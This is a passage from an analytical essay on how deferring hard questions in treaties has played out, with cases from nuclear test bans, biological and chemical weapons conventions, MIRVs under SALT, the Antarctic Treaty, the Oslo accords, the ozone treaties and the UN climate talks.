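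Better detection could not solve this problem, partly because some governments object to the treaty on other grounds. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, in part because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, so supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. In 1963 three governments could have signed a full ban among themselves. By 1996 more countries had nuclear weapons programmes, and the drafters gave each of them a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Delay only partly explains these vetoes, because the drafters could have chosen an easier rule. An early ban among three countries would also have been limited, since France and China would probably have ignored it as they ignored the partial ban.

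Better detection also shifted the argument to smaller explosions. Opponents in the United States still said nobody could verify the ban. Late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On-site inspections could help settle such accusations, but they become available only once the treaty is in force, and doubts about cheating help keep governments from ratifying it.

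Underground testing is thus contained at best. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a medical group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that all signatories are complying with the treaty. The larger nuclear powers have observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then. The moratorium now looks less secure because Washington and Moscow both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

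### Did the partial ban take the pressure off?

One criticism of the 1963 treaty is that it weakened the campaign for a full test ban by removing the main reason the public cared about nuclear tests. Before the treaty, campaigners could point to radioactive strontium in food and to the Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout from an American test in 1954. Underground tests gave them nothing so visible. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty eased anxiety about fallout and helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs also set conditions on future testing before they would support the treaty, which strengthened the commitment to go on testing. IPPNW notes that pressure for a complete ban continued, but the superpowers went on testing underground for almost thirty years.

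Defenders reply that no wider treaty was available, and the evidence favours them on a complete ban in 1963. Years of strong public anger over fallout had not resolved the disagreement about inspections. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs' opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate, and the Chiefs distrusted even the terms Kennedy was offering. The partial treaty had the Chiefs' conditional support, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

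Holding out for a full ban also did harm. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere, to be widened later, but Moscow rejected the proposal because it wanted a complete ban. The voluntary moratorium collapsed in 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. A US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. In the earlier formula, the agreed part, A, was worth a lot, and q, the chance of getting everything, was close to zero. So setting underground tests aside was the better choice, even if it made a later ban less likely.

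Critics of the 1963 treaty have a better case if they compare it with a partial ban plus a pause in underground tests than if they compare it with a complete ban. In November 1961 Moscow proposed a ban in the treaty's three environments, together with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests while the parties developed a control system. Washington and London rejected it. They had good reason to be suspicious, because the Soviet Union had broken the previous moratorium only two months earlier and the proposal included no inspections. Still, it offered a way to defer the underground question without making such tests routine. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators had come close to a similar arrangement, with inspections, before the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and the planned summit collapsed.

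### Splitting chemical from biological weapons

At first governments discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because they seemed easier to ban. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that a separate treaty would leave less pressure to ban chemical weapons. Critics made a similar argument about underground tests. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971, after the United States had renounced biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and required its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

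The chemical talks took another twenty years but produced the stronger treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its enforcement body can send inspectors to any member state for routine checks or to investigate suspected violations, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which examines security agreements for lessons about AI. It also oversees the destruction of stockpiles. Syria used chemical weapons while a member, so inspections do not guarantee compliance. But the parties did settle the question they had postponed, and they have put the agreement into practice.

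Learning contributed to this success. During the 1980s negotiators worked out which chemicals governments should declare and how inspectors should treat commercial plants, and several countries tried out inspections at their own factories. But the talks also needed a change in Soviet policy, which came in 1987 when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted compulsory inspections. Iraq's use of poison gas in its war with Iran gave governments another reason to act. The preparatory work gave negotiators a workable system by the time the politics changed, though it didn't cause that change.

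### The missing inspections for biological weapons

Negotiators had thought biological weapons were the easier subject, but the convention banning them still has no formal way to verify that countries have given them up. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds three layers of compliance measures (legally binding, politically binding and voluntary) and calls verification a fourth, "elusive" layer.

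The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the world learned of the programme only through defectors. Over the same years, it complied with the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. This casts doubt on the hope that one agreement builds trust for the next. Other countries could easily detect an atmospheric test, so Soviet compliance with that ban revealed little about how Moscow would behave when nobody could check.

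In 1994 a special conference on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a group to draft a legally binding instrument that could include verification measures, according to a presentation by the convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). By 2001 the group had a draft protocol. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that its inspections would not catch cheaters and could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. It then tried to end the group's mandate, and the talks stopped.

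Governments didn't formally discuss verification under the convention again for about 20 years (UNIDIR, 2023). In 2022 they created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, and its mandate mentioned "possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). When the group took up verification in December 2023, many governments still seemed to be in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" (UNIDIR, 2024). They still differed on what verification should be for, half a century after the convention opened for signature.

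CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. They had settled most of a list of topics that future talks on verification might cover, partly by borrowing wording from the convention's own prohibitions. They found it harder to agree on whether any resulting arrangements could be "legally binding," a phrase the United States had raised questions about at the start of the session. All the agreed text remained provisional until the group adopted the whole report.

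Even a successful report would not create inspections, because its verification text concerns what a further working group should discuss. Some delegations suggested in 2025 that this new group could meet for 20 days a year, according to CBW Events. By the standard used for Iraq's constitutional review committee, handing the issue to another group would be another postponement. If the current group fails to agree, governments could lose what they have gained since 2022. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over that year's conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. The group's tenth session opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. He noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological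 weapons* (2026). The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

### Why waiting helped with chemical weapons

A dispute can wait for twenty years and still end in a strong agreement, as the chemical convention shows. The test ban negotiators solved the technical problem that first divided them but still failed to bring the treaty into force. Three differences between the cases stand out, though with so few cases it is hard to say which mattered most.

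Inspection works better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. A militarily useful chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of material, production plants and storage sites, which inspectors can find and measure. A biological programme can start with a tiny sample, grow it in equipment that also makes vaccines, and quickly destroy the evidence. Underground nuclear tests fall in between, because monitoring stations around the world can detect a large one but may miss a very small one. Researchers who spend twenty years on these verification problems will therefore make more progress on some than on others.

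Governments also used the time differently. Seismologists shared data and tested their network, and chemical negotiators tried out inspections. On biological weapons, governments held no formal talks about verification for two decades, and when they returned they had to begin with basic concepts. They seem to have learned little from waiting alone. But this difference may partly result from the first one, because governments are more willing to pay for technical work when they expect it to succeed.

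In August 2026, the working group's chair used delay more productively on a small scale. On the second day, he took economic sanctions, one of the most divisive subjects, off the main meeting's agenda and asked India to consult other delegations about them. By the final day, delegates had agreed on most of a paragraph about restrictions on transfers. The subject waited only three days, and India, later joined by Norway, was responsible for it during that time.

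The third difference is who gained from delay. By the late 1980s neither superpower had much reason to protect its old chemical stockpiles, which were expensive and dangerous to store. But underground testing had powerful supporters, since weapons designers could use each additional year to improve their designs. In 1988 six non-nuclear countries proposed turning the partial test ban into a complete one, but each of the three original parties could veto amendments, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. The United States and Britain opposed the change, even though seismic monitoring was far better than in 1963. A country with a secret biological weapons programme gains most from the lack of inspections, but companies and biodefence laboratories also avoid outside scrutiny. Because the convention already bans biological weapons, governments face less public pressure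 to agree to inspections than they would if the weapons were legal.

A government estimating p1 could therefore ask whether the other side would sign if cheating were impossible to hide. If the answer is yes, as it probably was for the American senators who demanded a foolproof test ban in 1960, technical work during the delay may be enough to bring agreement closer. The Joint Chiefs of 1963 would have said no, because they wanted to keep testing. More revealing inspections for biological weapons might also expose more commercial and military secrets, so they could meet more resistance unless researchers find ways to check for weapons without exposing those secrets.

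## Whether the disputed activity stands still in the meantime

Underground nuclear testing still had powerful supporters in 1988 partly because it had never stopped. When negotiators set aside a dispute over something people are building or land they are settling, the activity usually continues, and it can change what each side will accept later. Negotiators try to prevent this with standstill clauses, which are promises not to change the disputed situation until the dispute is resolved. The effect of these clauses depends on which activities they stop.

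### Missiles limited, warheads unlimited

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a standstill for long-range missiles. For five years, neither could build new silos, and each could add launchers on submarines only by giving up older launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Both could still modernise their missiles, and the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. American engineers had recently developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile deliver several warheads to different targets.

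MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 by firing 20, and it keeps the other 80. Both sides then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even though their forces are equal.

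Washington left MIRVs out because it was ahead, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history that draws on American archives. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted a technological lead to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences under the slogan "stop where we are", but Nixon forbade him to present it. Congress was pressing for restraint, so in April 1970 the White House made an offer it expected Moscow to refuse. It would have banned testing and deploying MIRVs but not producing them, and required on-site inspections.

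The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections. It had not yet tested a MIRV, so it would have stayed behind under the American terms but could have caught up under its own. In *Why MIRV?*, the arms control analyst Krepon quotes a suspicion that both governments wanted to keep MIRVs while appearing to favour a ban.

A ban also had an unwritten deadline. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a MIRV worked, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. The United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles by June 1969, planned 21 more over the next year, and finished in the summer of 1970. After that, a ban on tests would have left only the Americans with a working MIRV, and a ban on deployment would have needed the inspections that Moscow rejected. That June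 John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that MIRVs would probably not be negotiable later if they became detached from the rest of the package. (Such deadlines could pass even faster in AI, where capabilities change within months.)

The first American missiles with MIRVs went on alert on 19 August 1970, and the first submarine to carry them left on patrol on 31 March 1971 (Norris and Cochran, *US – USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, 1997). The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973. Kieninger dates their first deployment on land to 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV* dates it to 1975 and their first deployment at sea to 1978. The table gives the Pentagon's published counts of warheads on missiles and bombers, which Norris and Cochran consider too low.

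| Date | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | over 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet total rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 11,540 in 1989. Kissinger had told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if Moscow deployed MIRVs, and it did. The problem was that so many Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles. By about 1980 the Soviet Union had 5,630 there, compared with some 2,200 on the American side, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). More than 3,000 of the Soviet warheads were on just 308 very large missiles, enough to aim two at every American silo with hundreds to spare. American officials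 had foreseen this in 1969, when they calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could deliver 3,200 warheads against American silos.

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he should have thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a "MIRVed world" would be like. But he had described the coming threat to American silos in a July 1970 memo to Nixon, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), and the Senate had raised the problem too, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*. In 1983 he argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads had made the SALT approach obsolete, because an attacker could hope to overwhelm fixed missile sites even when the two sides had equal forces.

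According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SALT I's limits on launchers encouraged both sides to load more warheads onto each one. Smith had similarly warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would divert the arms race into "the permitted channels". But the United States had approved its MIRV programme in 1965 and deployed the first missiles almost two years before signing, so the agreement cannot explain the American decision. It may have had more influence on how many warheads the Soviet Union later added. Much of the harm would therefore have happened anyway, and under the earlier rule only the remainder counts towards L, the interim loss.

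The programme also outlasted its original justification. A treaty the two governments signed on the same day in 1972 restricted each side to two missile defence sites, which left few defences for MIRVs to overwhelm. When a senator asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1974 why the United States needed MIRVs if Moscow was not deploying such defences, he replied that it did not, according to Krepon. The Air Force kept installing them and had 550 of the new land-based missiles by July 1975.

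### Trying to put the limit back

In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kieninger quotes Kissinger admitting privately that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to put it forward. The following year Brezhnev insisted on equal limits, and in November 1974 he and President Ford provisionally agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs.

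The number of missiles that a limit would allow the Soviet Union kept rising. Kissinger recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that some American officials had hoped to hold it to 360 land-based missiles with MIRVs. In 1974 Washington thought Brezhnev's offer of 1,000 intolerable, but the SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed 1,200. The United States never ratified the treaty, though it observed the limits for several years and in 1985 took a missile submarine out of service to stay within them.

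START II, which the two presidents signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force, as Wasil and colleagues note. Russia abandoned it in 2002, after the United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences. The United States reduced its own land-based MIRVs without a treaty. It retired its last ten-warhead missiles in 2005 and decided in 2010 to put a single warhead on each remaining land-based missile. Russia still had about 1,100 warheads on 331 land-based missiles that year.

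This dispute became entrenched by the standard set out earlier. In 1969, a ban would have required the United States to give up a programme still in testing and the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon it did not yet have. Ten years later, both would have had to dismantle weapons they relied on. Kieninger thinks Nixon missed a unique chance, but nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban, because Nixon never let Smith ask.

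### How the Antarctic Treaty took away the reason to race

Seven of the twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved a "basis of claim", or grounds for making one later, and other countries recognised no claims, as Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* describes. In international law, a government generally strengthens its claim to territory by acting as the authority there, and may weaken it by letting a rival do so without protest. Each claimant therefore had a reason to build huts, open post offices and object when others did the same. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

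Article IV, in United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), deals with this problem in two paragraphs. The first protects the position that each government held when it signed:

- A government with a claim does not give it up.
- A government with only a basis of claim does not give that up or weaken it.
- No government changes its position on whether to recognise anyone else's claim.

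Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any right of sovereignty. Governments also may not make new claims or enlarge existing ones.

The word "denying" matters as much as "supporting". Without it, a claimant that stayed away might fear its rivals would later use its absence against it. Under Article IV, Britain neither strengthens its legal claim by building a hut nor weakens it by ignoring an Argentine one.

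Article IV restricts territorial claims but does not stop any other activity. Other articles ban military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and allow observers from the treaty's voting members to inspect any station at any time. Under another article, a country that joined later can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Governments therefore still have a reason to compete for a presence there, now to gain a vote rather than land.

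The freeze on claims has lasted for the 65 years since the treaty took effect, but some governments seem to be preparing for its possible end. In 2009 Argentina included the seabed off its Antarctic claim when it asked a UN commission to recognise the limits of its continental shelf. Australia had submitted similar data in 2004 but asked the commission not to consider it for the time being. China, which makes no claim, opened its fifth Antarctic station in 2024.

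### A standstill promise that did not stop building

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization tried a temporary version of the same idea in the Oslo process. Their *Declaration of Principles on Interim Self Government Arrangements* (1993) provided for five years of Palestinian self-government and postponed Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements and borders to later talks on a permanent settlement. Under the declaration, agreements for the interim period were not to prejudice the outcome of those talks. This provision covered only agreements, whereas the Antarctic clause also covers activities.

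The Interim Agreement of 1995, in United Nations' *Letter dated 27 December 1995 from the Permanent Representatives* (1995), went further. One clause preserved each side's existing rights, claims and positions, much like the first paragraph of Article IV. In another, a standstill clause, both sides promised to take no step that would change the "status" of the West Bank and Gaza before the final talks ended. Palestinian negotiators argued that building settlements broke this promise. Israeli governments held that "status" meant legal status, and that the clause therefore ruled out annexation or a declaration of Palestinian statehood but not new houses. No outside body could settle the argument, because arbitration required both sides' consent.

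Settlement building continued. The number of settlers outside East Jerusalem rose from 116,300 in 1993 to 183,900 in 1999, when the interim period was due to end, according to *Israeli Settler Population Since 1967* (2017) by Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes the settlements. It reached 198,300 in 2000, when the two leaders met at Camp David and failed to agree. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *Number of Settlers in the Israeli Settlements in the West Bank*, which includes East Jerusalem, shows a rise from 268,756 in 1993 to 379,099 in 2000. Builders started 4,683 homes in the settlements in 2000, nearly three times as many as in 1997, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Statistics on Israeli Settlement Construction*.

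The standstill clause did not stop the settlements from growing, but not all of this growth can be attributed to the decision to postpone. According to Peace Now's figures, the settler population grew by about 12 percent a year in the seven years before 1993 and by about 8 percent a year in the seven years after, though it grew by more people in the second period. It might have grown just as fast without the Oslo agreements.

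People still disagree about why the process failed. Many Palestinians, and Israeli critics of the settlements, argue that settlement building convinced Palestinians that Israel would never leave. Israeli governments have blamed suicide bombings by Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and say the Palestinian leadership did too little to prevent them. Some observers emphasise an Israeli extremist's murder of Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in November 1995. Others think the two sides were too far apart on Jerusalem and refugees for any interim arrangement to succeed. Several of these explanations could be true together, since a long interim period gave opponents on both sides time to act.

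The obstacle posed by settlements could probably still have been overcome in 2000. President Clinton's proposals that December would have given the Palestinians 94 to 96 percent of the West Bank, while leaving about 80 percent of the settlers in areas that Israel would annex. Roughly 40,000 settlers would have had to move or live under Palestinian rule. By January 2024 there were 517,407 settlers, not counting those in East Jerusalem, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Total Population of Jewish Settlements By Year*. If the same share fell outside the annexed areas, more than 100,000 would now face that choice. Settlement growth has therefore made the dispute harder to settle, whatever caused the failure in 2000.

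### Freezing a claim or freezing an activity

Both the Antarctic Treaty and the Oslo agreements preserved legal positions, but this did much more good in Antarctica, probably because the disputed activities were valuable for different reasons. A British hut in Antarctica in the 1950s was valuable largely as evidence for Britain's claim, so making it worthless as evidence removed much of the reason to build it. A settlement gives homes to people who vote in Israeli elections. Even if both sides had agreed that no house built after 1995 could support a claim, an Israeli government would have found it just as hard to evacuate the residents. A legal disclaimer would have been pointless for MIRVs, because the warheads threatened silos whatever the two governments agreed.

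Freezing legal positions can therefore be enough when an activity is useful mainly for strengthening a claim. If the activity is useful in itself, negotiators have to stop it and define it in a way both sides can check. SALT I did this successfully for launchers. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and in about 1980 the Soviet Union had some 1,400 land-based missiles, fewer than the 1,607 it was allowed. By contrast, the Oslo standstill depended on a word that each side could interpret for itself.

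A freeze on the activity is harder to get, however, because the side that benefits from the activity may refuse to pause. A freeze also tends to favour whoever is ahead. Moscow rejected an American proposal to freeze strategic weapons in 1964, when it had far fewer missiles, and Brezhnev refused to stop testing MIRVs in 1973, also because the Soviet Union was behind. In 1969, when Smith made his proposal, the two arsenals were close to equal overall, but the United States was already ahead in MIRVs. A government in that position may feel it would lose almost as much from a standstill as from a final settlement.

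Antarctica may also have been an easy case because there was little to fight over. Nobody lived there permanently in 1959, and nobody could mine it at a profit. The claimants still cared enough to fire warning shots, and Britain tried to take Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice in 1955. But the claimants cared mostly about the claims themselves, which is when a clause like Article IV works best.

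A harder test came in the 1980s, when governments began to seriously consider mining in Antarctica. Mining could be profitable whether or not it strengthened a territorial claim, and Article IV did not settle who could mine. Governments negotiated a convention to regulate mining in 1988 but soon dropped it. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead, adding a freeze on the activity to the existing freeze on claims.

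The mining ban has held, though no company has yet had a strong commercial reason to break it. British members of parliament heard evidence in 2024 that Russian survey ships might be looking for oil. Governments are having more trouble restricting fishing, which is already profitable. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves in the Southern Ocean. In 2024 the commission that regulates fishing there failed to renew a rule that spread the krill catch across several areas. The following season the fleet reached the overall catch limit for the first time, and the fishery had to close early.

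## How early climate rules shaped the disputes they left open

China and Russia can keep blocking marine reserves in the Southern Ocean because the fishing commission there decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Such a rule affects every later dispute, including ones nobody foresaw when governments agreed on it. The UN climate talks show how these effects can develop over decades, because governments have negotiated under the same convention since 1992 and left several of the hardest questions open in the first few years.

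Negotiators of the 1992 climate treaty used a method that lawyers call framework-then-protocol. Governments first sign a framework convention, which states a shared aim, sets up regular meetings and a secretariat, and commits members to research and reporting. They later negotiate binding limits in a protocol, which is a separate treaty that each member can join or refuse. Supporters expect the meetings and research to make the limits easier to agree on. They had good reason to expect this in 1992, because the method had just worked for the ozone layer.

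### Thirty months from Vienna to Montreal

The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in spray cans and refrigerators in the 1980s, destroy the layer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, describes as a "simple framework for cooperation and research" with very little on emissions.

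Governments had tried to agree on a protocol as well as a convention. According to UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*, a speech by the agency's head to the Vienna conference, a working group had met seven times in three years to draft both. The protocol failed because each side proposed limits that would fall mostly on the other. The United States and its allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which the United States had largely done already. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its factories had plenty of unused capacity. Governments set the limits aside but passed a resolution asking UNEP to start new negotiations. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits this resolution with making quick action possible.

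Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The hole alarmed the public, but the negotiators didn't yet have proof of its cause. In November 1987, two months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a scientific conference confirmed that chlorine chemicals were mainly responsible, according to the chronology in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

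Industry's interests had also changed. American consumers had turned away from CFC sprays, which made those products less profitable. In 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, still saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. American producers feared that such unilateral regulation by Washington would restrict them alone. That autumn they therefore backed international limits that would also bind their European competitors. Their support mattered because DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape their governments' positions, as Falkner (2005) explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

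Substitutes for most uses of CFCs were not yet on sale. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market. Governments that waited for substitutes before agreeing on limits might have waited a long time, because companies needed the prospect of limits before they would develop any. The protocol required a 50 percent cut in five major CFCs. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

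Governments settled this deferred dispute within thirty months. The Vienna Convention helped by giving them a mandate and a place to negotiate. But if American industry hadn't changed its position, they might have repeated their argument about spray cans and factories.

### Four questions the climate treaties postponed

In 1992 governments used the same method for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). They agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and to meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP. Rich countries accepted only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Governments put off binding limits and later put off other questions too.

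| Question | When it arose | Later decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at the conference | 1995 | none | 31 years so far |
| Commitments for developing countries | 1995 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 20 years |
| Money for loss and damage | 1991 | fund, 2022 | 31 years |
| Carbon-market rules | 2015 | 2021 and 2024 | 6 to 9 years |

### The voting rule

The convention required the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains why the conference failed to do so. The secretariat had based its draft rules on earlier environmental treaties. Under draft rule 42, governments would seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, insisted on consensus alone.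 Lobbyists with links to American fossil fuel interests advised them and passed notes to their delegates during meetings, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. The conference was about to decide whether to negotiate binding limits, and a consensus rule would let the oil exporters block any resulting protocol.

Money was another obstacle. Developing countries wanted to decide financial questions by vote, while donors, especially the United States and France, wanted to decide them by consensus because they would have been outvoted. A rule requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients might have satisfied both groups, but the United States and some European countries rejected it.

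The conference postponed the matter for a year, and it has applied all the draft rules except rule 42 ever since. In 1996 its president suggested a majority of seven-eighths, but governments kept to their positions. The UNFCCC secretariat calculated that with 171 parties voting, a proposal would have needed 150 votes, so 22 countries could still have blocked it. OPEC had only about a dozen members and would have needed allies to do so.

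Adopting a voting rule still requires consensus, so any opponent can veto it. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around this by writing voting into the convention itself, which governments can amend by a three-quarters majority. The idea never attracted enough support, and the conference stopped discussing it in 2018. Goodfellow (2026), a blogger who campaigns for voting, reported in *The COP we need* that governments again left it in abeyance on the first day of COP31, in November 2026.

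Oil exporters gained most from the delay. Joseph Winters argued in a 2025 article in The Energy Mix that they are content with the status quo, so they can refuse to compromise and wait for everyone else to give way. Depledge writes that governments have abandoned, weakened or postponed "countless decisions" because of a handful of objections.

It is uncertain how much difference voting would have made. Countries adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without it, and chairs have sometimes declared a consensus over objections, as in 2010, when only Bolivia objected. A country that loses a vote on a protocol can also refuse to join it. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, argues that voting is faster than consensus and would let a large group of countries move ahead without the reluctant ones. He thinks the right to vote can help even if nobody uses it, since a country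 that can be outvoted has more reason to compromise. He notes that members of the Montreal Protocol had the right to vote and still passed everything by consensus. This gives his argument some support, but they also had an easier problem. Depledge favours voting but told Winters that its absence "is not the number one reason" for slow progress.

The voting rule has become entrenched. In 1995 there was wide support for a last-resort vote, at least on matters other than money. By 2011 a proposal that OPEC could not have defeated alone still failed to win enough support. Governments now avoid voting even on procedural points where the rules allow it. Kemp calls this path dependency, meaning that an early choice limits later ones because people build their habits and expectations around it. Vihma, in *Climate of Consensus*, considers majority voting politically unrealistic and would rather improve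 how the conference reaches consensus.

### Commitments for developing countries

The Berlin conference agreed to negotiate binding limits. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, brought down her gavel over the objections of some OPEC members (The Moscow Times, *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks*, 2013). Under this decision, the Berlin Mandate, the new talks would introduce no new commitments for developing countries. That condition allowed India to win most developing countries' support for the talks, which isolated the oil exporters. The exemption also seemed fair to many governments because rich countries had caused most of the problem. In 1995 the average American still emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person.

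In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any protocol that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. Five months later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

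Meanwhile, the exempt countries' economies were growing fast. China's emissions overtook those of the United States in the mid-2000s and roughly tripled between 1995 and 2015. Kyoto also gave exempt countries a financial reason to stay exempt. They could cut emissions at home and sell the cuts as credits to rich countries, while a country with its own limit would have needed some of those cuts to meet it. China sold more credits than any other country.

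At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States, China and several other large economies drafted an accord under which rich and developing countries would each list their own targets or actions. Six countries objected in the final session, so the conference could not adopt it. Governments took up much of its content the following year and agreed in 2011 to negotiate a deal that would apply to all countries. They completed it in Paris in 2015, after a joint announcement by the United States and China had made agreement more likely.

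Every member of the Paris Agreement must submit a climate pledge every five years, but each member chooses what to pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it. This settled whether developing countries would have commitments, but in return governments gave up Kyoto's binding limits for rich countries. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments never adopted. The draft puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement.

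Fast-growing developing countries, above all China, gained the most from the twenty-year delay. American opponents of climate policy also gained, because the exemption gave them an argument no senator would vote against. The issue counts as settled by the standard used for Australia's franchise law, since governments decided it and now apply the decision. They still disagree about how much each country should do and who should pay.

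### Loss and damage

Diplomats use the term "loss and damage" for harm that countries cannot prevent by adapting, such as land lost to the sea. In 1991, while governments were drafting the convention, Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed an insurance pool that rich countries would have paid into according to their economic output and emissions. The convention only mentions insurance as something for governments to consider. Rich countries resisted going further, largely because they feared that payments would imply legal liability.

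The island states then made progress one institution at a time. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, lists an international mechanism from 2013, a network for technical help that governments began to set up in 2019, and a fund that they agreed to create in 2022. The fund issued its first call for proposals in late 2025.

In Paris, the island states obtained a separate article on loss and damage. In exchange, they accepted a statement in the accompanying decision that the article provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". Contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary, so the countries that asked for help in 1991 have no right to be paid from it. Rich countries gained from the delay because they paid nothing into such a fund for three decades and had a strong say in its terms.

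States have agreed to have a fund. They still disagree about liability, but that disagreement has not stopped the fund from operating. This may change, because the 2015 statement covers only one article of one agreement, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states that breach their climate obligations may owe reparations.

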